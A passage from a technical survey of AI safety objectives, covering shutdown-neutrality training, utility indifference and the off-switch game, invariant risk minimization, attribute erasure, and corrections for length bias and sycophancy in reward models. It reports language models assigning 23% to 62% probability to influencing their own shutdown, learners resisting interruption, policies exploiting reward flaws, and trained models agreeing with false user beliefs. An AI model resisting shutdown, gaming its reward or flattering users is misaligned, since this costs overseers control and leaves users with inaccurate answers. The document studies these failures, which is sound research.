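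| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before | After DReST | Prompts on which this was the likeliest choice, before | After DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

These results are encouraging because the models had never trained on gambles. On control questions, Qwen was nearly indifferent when influencing shutdown carried no penalty, as the theory predicts. Llama remained reluctant to influence it even when doing so would have improved its score for every length, so it seems to have learned a more general habit of leaving shutdown alone. All of these questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers have not yet tested DReST on agents doing long tasks.

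Thorstad's main objection is the loss in performance. An agent that is neutral in the way it was trained to be delays shutdown only half the time, even if the extra steps would let it collect a thousand more coins, and the usefulness score doesn't measure this loss. Thornley argues that in realistic, uncertain settings the agent would work as hard as one that believes it can't affect when it stops. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this.

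As with utility indifference, the agent's preferences under this proposal do not by themselves stop it from creating other agents that resist shutdown. One of the researchers accepts this in a comment on the LessWrong post, but adds that exact copies would also be neutral and that the agent would not sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing.

### Verdicts on the four proposals

Utility indifference counts as "premise failed". Armstrong's theorem is correct for an event with a fixed probability, but the coin example shows that an agent can still exploit the scheme when the button press depends on how things turn out. No one seems to have tested utility indifference on trained agents.

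Safe interruptibility held when tested in one small environment with the kind of learner the theorem covers. The theorem doesn't cover A2C, so A2C's resistance to being switched off doesn't contradict it. But that resistance is a reason for concern about current language models, because their training is closer to A2C than to Q-learning.

The off-switch game is another case of "premise failed". Its inequality is correct, but the robot can gain by avoiding the switch if its model of people is wrong or if it knows things the human doesn't. This evidence also comes from mathematical examples.

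The DReST theorem held when tested. Neutrality was close to its maximum in language models and about three quarters of the maximum in new gridworlds. The further prediction, that such agents will not accept a loss to avoid shutdown, has only partial support, since the two larger models still gave that option a probability of 23% to 30%.

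## Objectives meant to make classifiers ignore misleading features

A classifier only assigns labels, so it can't tamper with feedback or resist shutdown. It can still rely on a feature that goes with the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere, which researchers call shortcut learning. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so it learns to label green landscapes as cows and fails on a cow standing on a beach. Researchers have designed several objectives to discourage shortcut learning, and the same ideas apply to reward models.

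Arjovsky and colleagues built a test from images of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then switched a quarter of the labels at random, so that the digit predicted the label only 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in another, but only 10% in the test data.

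| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from the digit alone | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the training data. In that data, colour predicts the label better than the digit does, so this objective gives the model an incentive to use colour.

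### Looking for features that work everywhere

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses the difference between the training environments. It splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Write Rᵉ for the average error in environment e. IRM minimises

the sum over training environments of Rᵉ(w∘Φ),

on condition that w is the best possible classifier for those features in every training environment. Colour fails this condition. A classifier that sees only the colour should be 90% confident in the first environment and 80% confident in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. The digit meets the condition because the right confidence is 75% in both.

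Checking the condition exactly would require finding the best classifier again for every representation, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. In this practical version, called IRMv1, Φ produces the prediction itself and w is just a number that multiplies it. Training minimises the sum over environments of

Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · [the derivative of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1]².

If scaling every prediction slightly up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the derivative of the error with respect to that scale is not zero there, and the objective adds a penalty weighted by λ.

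Their theorem covers the linear case. It assumes that the label is a weighted sum of hidden stable variables, plus zero-mean noise independent of them. The d inputs are a linear mixture of these variables and other, possibly misleading ones, and a linear formula can recover the stable variables from the inputs. The representation is also linear and has rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent features. With more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied training environments, any predictor that meets the IRM condition in all of them also meets it in every other environment where the stable relationship holds.

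Roughly, each new environment adds an equation that the predictor must satisfy, until only the stable solutions remain. The environments must differ enough for the equations to be independent, so two random halves of one dataset would not count as two environments. With 10 inputs and a representation of rank 5, the theorem requires more than 7 environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues tried to prove a similar result for nonlinear models but could not. Their test with coloured digits used a neural network and two environments, so the theorem doesn't explain its success.

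### Predictors that only look stable

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many training environments IRM needs to ignore misleading features in a related linear model. Each feature has a normal distribution whose mean depends on the label, and for the misleading features the mean also depends on the environment. Apart from degenerate cases, the best solution under IRM ignores the misleading features if and only if there are more training environments than misleading features.

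IRM can fail when there are too few training environments. Suppose there are two, with two misleading features. In examples with a positive label, the features average 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second. In examples with a negative label, the averages have the opposite sign, and all the variances are equal. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3 for positive examples in both environments, so the same classifier based on the sum is best in both. IRM therefore allows the classifier to use the sum, which lowers the training error. If the averages for positive examples are −2 and −1 at test time, the sum points to the wrong label. A third training environment with averages of 2 and 2 would prevent this failure, because the sum would average 4 there.

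Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a combination exists whenever there are at least as many misleading features as environments and the environments' means are linearly independent. For images, they expect misleading features to far outnumber environments.

Training on more environments may not help a nonlinear model. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features near the training data and matches the solution from ordinary training everywhere else. The region near the training data contains all but an exponentially small share of the training examples, so the invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different environment, almost every example falls outside that region. If the misleading correlations have also reversed strongly enough, the predictor misclassifies nearly every example. This proves that a bad solution can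 score almost perfectly under the penalised objective, but not that training would find it.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a different problem, which affects the practical version. They reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. The digit is now right 90% of the time everywhere, while the colour is right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% at test. The labels are +1 and −1, so a prediction of 0.8 means 90% confidence in +1. The practical version below has an unlimited penalty weight.

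| Objective | Prediction when digit and colour both indicate +1 | Prediction when only the digit indicates +1 | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

All three predictors choose the label that the digit indicates, but colour affects confidence most in practical IRM. When digit and colour both indicate +1, the average label is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other, so practical IRM's prediction of 0.96 is slightly too high. When only the digit indicates +1, the averages are 0.38 and 0.50, so its prediction of 0.29 is too low. Scaling all the predictions up would worsen the first error, and scaling them down would worsen the second. These effects balance, so the penalty is zero in both environments even though the predictor is not stable. Adding any number of environments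 in which the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time would not change the result.

When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with these proportions, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training. Its disadvantage became clearer in networks that processed colour separately from shape. On the original coloured digits, IRMv1 did clearly better than ordinary training, but Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen its settings partly by performance in the test environment. If they had chosen them by the training objective, they would have picked a model with a higher test loss than one that always predicts 0.

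The linear theorem is still correct, but its outcome is "premise failed" because these failures occur where its assumptions don't hold. Either there are too few environments, the model is nonlinear or, in the two-bit case, the noise flips labels instead of being added independently.

### Larger comparisons

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both worked on the original IRM paper, ran the broadest test of IRM in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets, holding out one environment for testing each time. They also compared three ways of choosing each algorithm's settings.

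| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

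IRM had a clear advantage only on coloured digits, and only when the researchers could tune it on the test environment, which a developer facing an unknown environment can't do. With the same tuning, it averaged 69.0% accuracy on the other six datasets, against 70.7% for ordinary training. None of the other algorithms beat ordinary training by more than a percentage point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. But most of these datasets vary the style of the pictures and have no feature whose meaning reverses, so they test IRM's general usefulness more than its ability to remove a known shortcut.

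Smaller tests on coloured digits gave mixed results. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used the original IRM code on its own version of the task and found no improvement over ordinary training, although a model that saw greyscale images did perfectly. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports test losses of 0.69 and 0.47 for IRMv1 on two versions, against 1.44 and 0.73 for ordinary training and 0.64 and 0.29 for the paper's own alternative. When the researchers enforced the IRM condition in another way, the loss on both versions, in training and at test, was 0.69, which a model would get by giving each label even odds. Kamath and colleagues had earlier found a similar failure in a strict form of IRM, which always predicted 0 after they changed the proportions in three training environments by half a percentage point or less to imitate sampling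 error.

Recent papers offer little new evidence. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists accuracies of 83.5% for IRM and 85.5% for ordinary training on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These figures appear to come from a later version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) also cites earlier work for its conclusion that IRM generalises poorly in theory and in practice.

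### Training against an adversary

If designers already know which feature they want a model to ignore, they can try to remove it from the representation. In adversarial removal, an encoder turns each input into a representation h, and a classifier uses h for the main task. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the unwanted attribute Z from h. The adversary minimises its own loss, while the encoder and classifier minimise

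task loss − adversary's loss.

For a fixed encoder, the best possible adversary has an average loss of H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z that remains once h is known. This can't exceed H(Z), the uncertainty without h, and equals it only if h and Z are independent. So if some encoder keeps everything the task needs and makes h independent of Z, it is optimal because it achieves the best value of both terms at once. At this ideal equilibrium, no program, however powerful, could recover anything about Z from h.

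The argument requires the best possible adversary. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this with Twitter messages. Their models predicted either a message's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the writer's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimates based partly on dialect. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time.

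During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, as if the attribute had disappeared. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its representations, using the same architecture and data as the adversary.

| Main task | Attribute | New classifier's accuracy without adversarial training | New classifier's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
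| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

On messages that the encoder had not seen in training, accuracy in predicting race in the sentiment task rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties helped only in some cases. Using five adversaries at once reduced accuracy for race in that task to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the main task.

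Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the encoder had hidden the attribute only in its training examples, but new classifiers could recover it from those too. This is probably because the encoder is trained to fool only the current adversary, which must keep adjusting as the encoder changes, while a new classifier can be trained on a fixed encoder for as long as necessary. The outcome is "premise failed" because the adversary did badly without being the best possible one. Its accuracy is therefore not enough to establish that the attribute is gone, although some earlier work had reported no other measure.

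### Erasure against linear readers

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) makes a narrower claim and needs no adversary. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, edits a representation so that no linear reader (a program that computes a weighted sum of the features) can predict the attribute better than by always giving the same answer. The paper proves that this holds for every convex loss if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the attribute. Convex losses include those normally used to fit linear readers.

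One direction of the proof takes three steps:

1. Because the loss is convex, a reader's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's average score.
2. Because the reader is linear, that average score is the score of the group's average representation.
3. If all groups have the same average representation, they all get the same score. So the reader's loss is at least that of a program that gives everyone this one score.

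Conversely, if the averages differ, some linear reader can use the difference to do better than a constant answer.

Equal averages also mean that no feature is correlated with the attribute. LEACE achieves this with an explicit formula:

new x = x − W⁺PW(x − average x).

The matrix W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and different directions are uncorrelated. P picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear edit, with or without a constant shift, removes the correlation with a smaller average squared change. For an attribute with two values, the formula removes a single direction.

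They tested it on the language model BERT's representations of short biographies. After the edit, linear classifiers could predict a person's gender only at chance. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The guarantee therefore held in this test for the linear classifiers it covers.

This claim has held up better than the adversarial one because its conditions are easier to meet and check. A developer can calculate the group averages and make them exactly equal, without relying on two competing networks to reach an equilibrium. Later work has built on the theorem. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way of removing a concept from a generative model's activations is a special case of LEACE when the data are standardised. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) recovers LEACE's condition within a broader framework.

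Nonlinear classifiers can still recover group information after LEACE is applied. Suppose a feature is always 0 for one group and equally often +1 or −1 for the other. Both groups average 0, so LEACE would leave the feature unchanged, and logistic regression would learn nothing about the group from it. A classifier that squares the feature would identify the group every time. Even a hand-set rule that assigns everything above 0.5 to the second group would be right 75% of the time if the groups were equally large. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers convex losses and not the accuracy of every possible threshold.

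Belrose and colleagues note that other researchers' methods for nonlinear erasure, when fitted against one type of nonlinear predictor, did not work well against others. They conjecture that preventing every nonlinear predictor from recovering an attribute, without destroying other information, is computationally infeasible without detailed knowledge of how the data was generated. In the worst case, the data could contain the attribute in encrypted form. They also leave open whether a network trained under linear erasure would learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly.

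Linear erasure can still have a large effect on a nonlinear network. When Belrose and colleagues removed linear information about parts of speech at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

Linear readers can also recover an attribute in situations the theorem doesn't cover. The averages are exactly equal only on the data used to fit the formula, and only for the population as a whole. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied chest X-rays that hospitals might share for diagnosing a collapsed lung. They used LEACE to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which is much more common in patients with that diagnosis. Readers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The same kind of leak appeared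 in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces.

They prove that linear erasure can't avoid this without giving up something else. Take any linear score, and suppose that within each diagnosis it has the same average with and without a tube: m₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and m₀ for the others. If 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung and 20% of those without one do, the overall averages for the two tube groups differ by

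(0.8 − 0.2) × (m₁ − m₀).

This is zero only if m₁ equals m₀, and then the score's average is the same for patients with and without a collapsed lung. A hospital that wants to keep linear information about the diagnosis must therefore choose between hiding the tube across all patients and hiding it within each diagnosis. The researchers' version of LEACE hides it within each diagnosis. This restores most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE loses, but someone can still guess from the diagnosis who is likely to have a tube.

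## Removing a named feature from a learned reward

Reward models, like classifiers, learn from examples and can rely on misleading features. Designers usually respond by naming a feature that earns undeserved reward, most often length, and trying to remove its contribution from the score. A policy trained on the corrected reward should then have nothing to gain from that feature.

### How a reward model comes to favour length

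People who compare two answers tend to pick the longer one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used a set of human judgements in which the longer answer was preferred in 58% of the test pairs. Some of this preference is reasonable, since longer answers often contain more useful detail, but some is habit. A reward model that scored answers only by length, with longer answers scoring higher, would match the human choice in 58% of the pairs.

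*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes length as a confounder. Length correlates with the content people value, but judges also prefer long answers for their length. Length is easy to learn, so a reward model trained to predict the judges' choices picks it up. Test data from the same source contain the same correlation, so the model still looks accurate. The error matters once a language model trains on the reward and starts writing longer answers without adding content.

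When Zhao and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on these judgements, it was right 81% of the time when people preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they preferred the shorter one.

### Splitting the score in two

Shen and colleagues train two reward models together, a main one with 7 billion parameters and a smaller one with 560 million. The smaller model learns faster and receives input with random noise added, which blurs the meaning of the text but leaves its length intact. They multiply the two models' outputs and train both models so that the product predicts the judges' choices. They then discard the smaller model and train the language model on the main one.

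The rationale is that a small model with little ability to understand text will learn the reward for length, so the main model will not need to learn it. There is no proof that this happens. On a logarithmic scale the product is a sum, and the training loss depends only on that sum, so moving some of the reward for length from one model to the other leaves the loss unchanged. The objective therefore does not force all of it into the small model. In practice, the main model's rewards were more even across lengths, and Shen and colleagues report that the language model's performance improved regardless of length.

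ODIN, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues, uses one network with two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and keeps only the quality output for reinforcement learning. It measures the Pearson correlation between length and reward, but a correlation of zero would rule out only a linear relationship. If medium-length answers earned the most reward and short and long ones earned equally little, the correlation could be zero and a policy could still earn more by writing medium-length answers.

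### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They assume that its score for an answer x is

r(x) = r*(x) + b(length of x),

where r* is the true reward and b is a smooth bias. They fit a curve to reward against length over a set of scored answers and subtract it.

Huang and colleagues state no theorem, but the argument is short. The height of the curve at a given length is b at that length plus the average true reward there. They assume the average true reward is the same at every length, so any difference in height between two lengths comes from b alone. Subtracting the curve from the learned reward then leaves the difference in true reward between any two answers.

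That assumption is the weak point. Suppose 300-word answers are better than 100-word ones by 0.5 points on average, and the reward model adds another 1 point for their length. The curve rises by 1.5 points, so the correction subtracts 1.5 and leaves the long answers' scores 0.5 points too low. Zhao and colleagues also doubt that human preferences are independent of length, because people often value detail and sometimes ask for it.

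Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, where a model must pick the better of two answers. The average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Accuracy rose by 3.1 percentage points on average when they also subtracted a fixed penalty per character.

They then used corrected rewards to label data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. An AI judge compared the models' answers with a baseline's. The correction raised the win rate, adjusted for answer length, by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 points for Gemma 2 9B.

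Huang and colleagues conclude that the weak correlation prevents reward hacking. However, they measured the correlation on the same answers they used to fit the curve, not on answers from a policy trained to exploit the corrected reward.

### Penalising dependence

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for a stronger property called counterfactual invariance: if an answer had been longer or shorter but otherwise the same, its reward would not have changed. Testing this directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in length, which are hard to produce. The researchers instead penalise a reward model whose scores have different distributions at different lengths. They sort answers into length bands and add to the training loss

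λ · (the sum, over pairs of bands, of the discrepancy between their rewards).

The discrepancy used here is maximum mean discrepancy, the largest gap between two groups' average values for any function in a chosen family. With a rich enough family, it is zero only if the two groups have identical distributions.

In Wang and colleagues' causal diagram, the part of an answer that length does not influence is independent of length, so a reward that uses only this part is also independent of length. The converse does not hold, and they call independence "merely a necessary condition".

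For example, suppose half the prompts ask for facts and half for stories, and both kinds get long and short answers equally often. A reward model gives 1 point to short factual answers and long stories, and 0 to everything else. Long and short answers each earn a point half the time, so the penalty is zero. A policy can still earn more by shortening its factual answers and lengthening its stories, even if this makes them no better. Huang and colleagues' correction would also leave this reward unchanged, because the average reward is 0.5 at both lengths.

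Wang and colleagues also applied their penalty to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. In their prompts, a user asked a question, suggested the correct answer and expressed doubt. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer 80% of the time and to the rejected one otherwise. They trained a Llama 3 8B model on each reward and sampled 50 answers per test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers were sycophantic for 93% of prompts. The penalty reduced this to 63%, or to 20% when the researchers applied it separately to preferred and rejected answers.

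This is a large effect, but the user was always right in these prompts, so the test measures the use of a stock phrase, not agreement with false claims. Other researchers have tried to penalise such agreement directly. In a test on film reviews, the stronger version weakened a misleading link between topics and positive ratings, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned those topics fell from 74% to 58%.

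### Fitting a curved bias during training

Zhao and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward from length alone. They train the reward model to predict human choices, with a penalty for any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two, eight steps at a time. The small network's predicted reward rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly.

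They offer no theorem. But if the small network always predicted reward from length as well as possible, zero correlation between its prediction and the reward would mean that every length has the same average reward. This is because the best prediction from length is the average reward at each length, and the covariance between the reward and that average equals the variance of the average, which is zero only if the average is the same at every length. Like the argument for adversarial removal, this one requires the best possible opponent, which here is the small network.

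The researchers compared four reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. They also had each model choose the best of eight answers, and compared its choices with the original language model's answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | Length-controlled win rate | Average length of chosen answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
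| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 148 |
| Fixed penalty per token | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 144 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 115 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 125 |

The method reduced the gap between the two accuracies from 24 points to 8, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. But choosing among eight answers puts little optimization pressure on a reward compared with hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

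### Zero by construction

At best, all these corrections constrain the reward on a fixed set of answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls the prompts and answers on which designers check a correction the audit distribution. The policy-induced distribution consists of the prompts and answers that arise once a policy has trained on the reward.

Their main example is a correction by projection. Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be measured features such as length and confidence. Least squares on the audit distribution splits the reward R into

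R = g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … + remainder,

where the average product of the remainder with each feature is zero. The projection subtracts g₁φ₁. What is left already has the form of a least-squares fit, with a weight of zero on φ₁ and the other weights unchanged. An audit that measures the weight on φ₁ will therefore always report success, whatever the reward model is like.

The remainder may be correlated with the features on another distribution. Let ℓ be an answer's length relative to the average, in hundreds of tokens, and let the reward be ℓ + ℓ². If the audit answers have lengths −1, 0 and 1 equally often, the fitted weight on length is 1. Subtracting ℓ leaves ℓ², which equals 1, 0 and 1 on these answers, so the fitted weight is zero. But a policy that writes answers of lengths 1, 2 and 3 gets rewards of 1, 4 and 9, so it has a strong incentive to write even longer ones. Lengths −1, −2 and −3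 get the same rewards, so the corrected reward also encourages ever shorter answers.

If the reward is exactly linear in the measured features, the weight stays zero everywhere. The correction can still have side effects, because features are correlated. Suppose a reward model pays 1 point per unit of length and 1 per unit of confidence, neither of which makes an answer better. In the starting policy, both features have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. With β at 1, the best policy shifts the average confidence by

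1 + ρ,

where the 1 comes from the reward for confidence and the ρ from the reward for length, which changes confidence along with it. After the projection, confidence shifts by 1. If longer answers tend to be less confident, with ρ at −0.5, the correction raises average confidence from 0.5 to 1. The reward for confidence has not changed, but the reward for length no longer holds it down.

### What an audit cannot distinguish

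The example now includes a third feature, quality, which is the true reward. The reward model also adds 1 point per unit of quality. Quality is uncorrelated with confidence but may be correlated with length. The table, adapted from Lamparth and colleagues' proof, shows the effect of removing length for four starting policies.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
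|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success, but with another bias increased |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audit data are the same in every row, so any score computed from the audit data is too, whether it measures ranking accuracy, win rate or correlation with length. No such score can therefore distinguish these four outcomes, even if it is computed with access to the true reward (Theorem 3.9).

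The proof shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. It assumes that the audit data contain no information about the starting policy. If designers draw the audit answers from the starting policy and know β, they can reweight the answers by the exponential of the reward and estimate what the trained policy will do. Lamparth and colleagues accept this but warn that the estimate is unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives. They also cite an earlier comparison in which the reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

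Their definition of substitution covers any change in the average of another unwanted feature, including a decrease, as long as the true reward does not improve. In their proof the second feature falls, but reversing the sign of one correlation, as in the table, makes it rise.

Scores based on rankings also don't reflect the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings the same, but has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. In the earlier padding example with β at 0.5, doubling the reward would raise the share of padded answers from 88% to 98%. Removing a feature usually changes the scale of the reward, so it can alter the policy in this way too.

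By Theorem 3.10, designers can always identify the right row of the table by training one policy on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, then comparing the average true reward and the average of every unwanted feature. The proof is almost immediate because these averages define the outcomes. In practice, designers need a good measure of the true reward and a complete list of unwanted features, since a bias could move to a feature that nobody measured. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with all this evidence.

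### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

The researchers looked for substitution in real training. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the scores of a larger reward model, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds for each penalty. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
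|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues expected a similar result because a length penalty discourages hedging.

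This is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm that an audit of length would miss, but weaker evidence about the mechanism. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and some of the drop in accuracy may have come from leaving out words that helped the model reach the right answer. By the researchers' definitions, that would be closer to overcorrection. They also set the size of the penalty by hand instead of estimating it from the reward model, and tested only one small language model.

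Length and sycophancy are also correlated, at least in some settings. The researchers examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people who had described a personal conflict and whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour them, but this did not happen in the GRPO experiment.

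### Retesting two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also retested Huang and colleagues' fitted curve and an earlier correction by some of the same researchers. The earlier correction finds and removes a direction for length inside the reward model. They applied both methods to five reward models, had each model choose the best of several answers, and checked how good the chosen answers were.

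On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the fitted curve cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. This correlation is the usual measure of success, but it pools answers to different prompts, whereas a policy gains only by giving a higher-scoring answer to the prompt it has. If hard questions get long answers and low scores, the pooled correlation can be zero even though the longer of two answers to the same question usually scores higher.

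After the correction, all four state-of-the-art reward models favoured shorter answers among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt. For three of them, this preference was stronger than any length preference they had before, in either direction. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers after the correction, and the link between length and reward was stronger than before for the four state-of-the-art models.

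The effect on quality was mixed. The length-controlled win rate fell below its uncorrected level in two cases and rose above it in two others. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points in one case. The other correction still improved results for four of the five reward models.

The outcome for the fitted curve, judged as a claim about incentives, is "premise failed". The subtraction is algebraically correct on pooled data, but its assumption of equal quality at every length doesn't cover competing answers to the same prompt. The projection has the same outcome in the calculated examples, where the measured weight is zero on the audit distribution but the incentive returns as soon as the policy leaves that distribution. The other corrections have no theorem to judge.

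### A bias that a policy exploited in both directions

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, found a similar problem in a different kind of learned reward. They trained a network, called a critic, to predict whether a solution to a maths problem would be correct. They then froze it and used its predictions as the only reward for further training, with no answer checker.

Long solutions are more often wrong, so a good predictor should give them lower scores on average. But the critic also gave lower scores to longer solutions when the problem and the outcome were the same (a correlation of −0.43), and a policy trained on the raw scores stopped reasoning.

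To correct this, Li and colleagues took 512 solutions with known outcomes, estimated how the score varied with length among correct solutions and among incorrect ones, and subtracted only that variation. This avoids Huang and colleagues' assumption that answers of every length are equally good, but it requires a way to check some of the answers, which is rarely available for open-ended questions.

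The policy still exploited the score's remaining dependence on length. It drifted towards shorter or longer solutions depending on how strongly the researchers had corrected the score. For a while it did better than a policy trained with an answer checker, but then lost the gain.

Replacing the corrected score with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 otherwise stopped the drift. With this reward, the policy matched one trained with the answer checker. Once a solution is above the threshold, changing its length does not increase its reward. Changing the length of a wrong solution just below the threshold could still increase its reward, so the threshold limits the incentive without removing it.

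## Penalising agreement so that sycophancy cannot grow

A program can measure the length of an answer, but it can't easily tell whether the answer is sycophantic, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, therefore count only agreement with a false belief as sycophancy. Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it can. An answer that agrees with this false belief is sycophantic.

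The paper defines A as 1 for an answer that endorses the user's view and 0 for one that doesn't. A model's sycophancy is its average A over prompts in which the user's view is false. The paper works out when RLHF increases this average, then derives a penalty that prevents the increase.

### When training increases agreement

The best policy under the usual objective is the starting policy reweighted by exp(r/β). Write E for an average under the starting policy. After training, average agreement is E[A · exp(r/β)] / Z, where Z is E[exp(r/β)]. Subtracting the starting agreement, E[A], leaves

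change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z.

So training raises agreement with a false belief exactly when agreement and the exponentiated reward have a positive covariance under the starting policy (Theorem 1). For a single prompt, let p be the starting probability of agreement, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) among agreeing and correcting answers. The formula becomes

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

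If the starting model almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero and moderate training changes little.

The strength of optimization is 1/β. When it is low, only average rewards matter, so agreement rises if agreeing answers earn more on average. Stronger optimization can reverse this result if rare answers earn very high rewards. Suppose agreeing always earns 1, while 90% of corrections earn 0 and 10% earn 5. Corrections average only 0.5, so weak optimization increases agreement. But at a strength of 1, m₁ is 2.7 and m₀ is 15.7, so agreement falls.

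### How the bias gets into the reward

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that people prefer the first. Answers that agree with the user therefore have a higher average reward than answers that correct the user exactly when the average log-odds of people preferring the agreeing answer, taken over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, is positive (Theorem 4).

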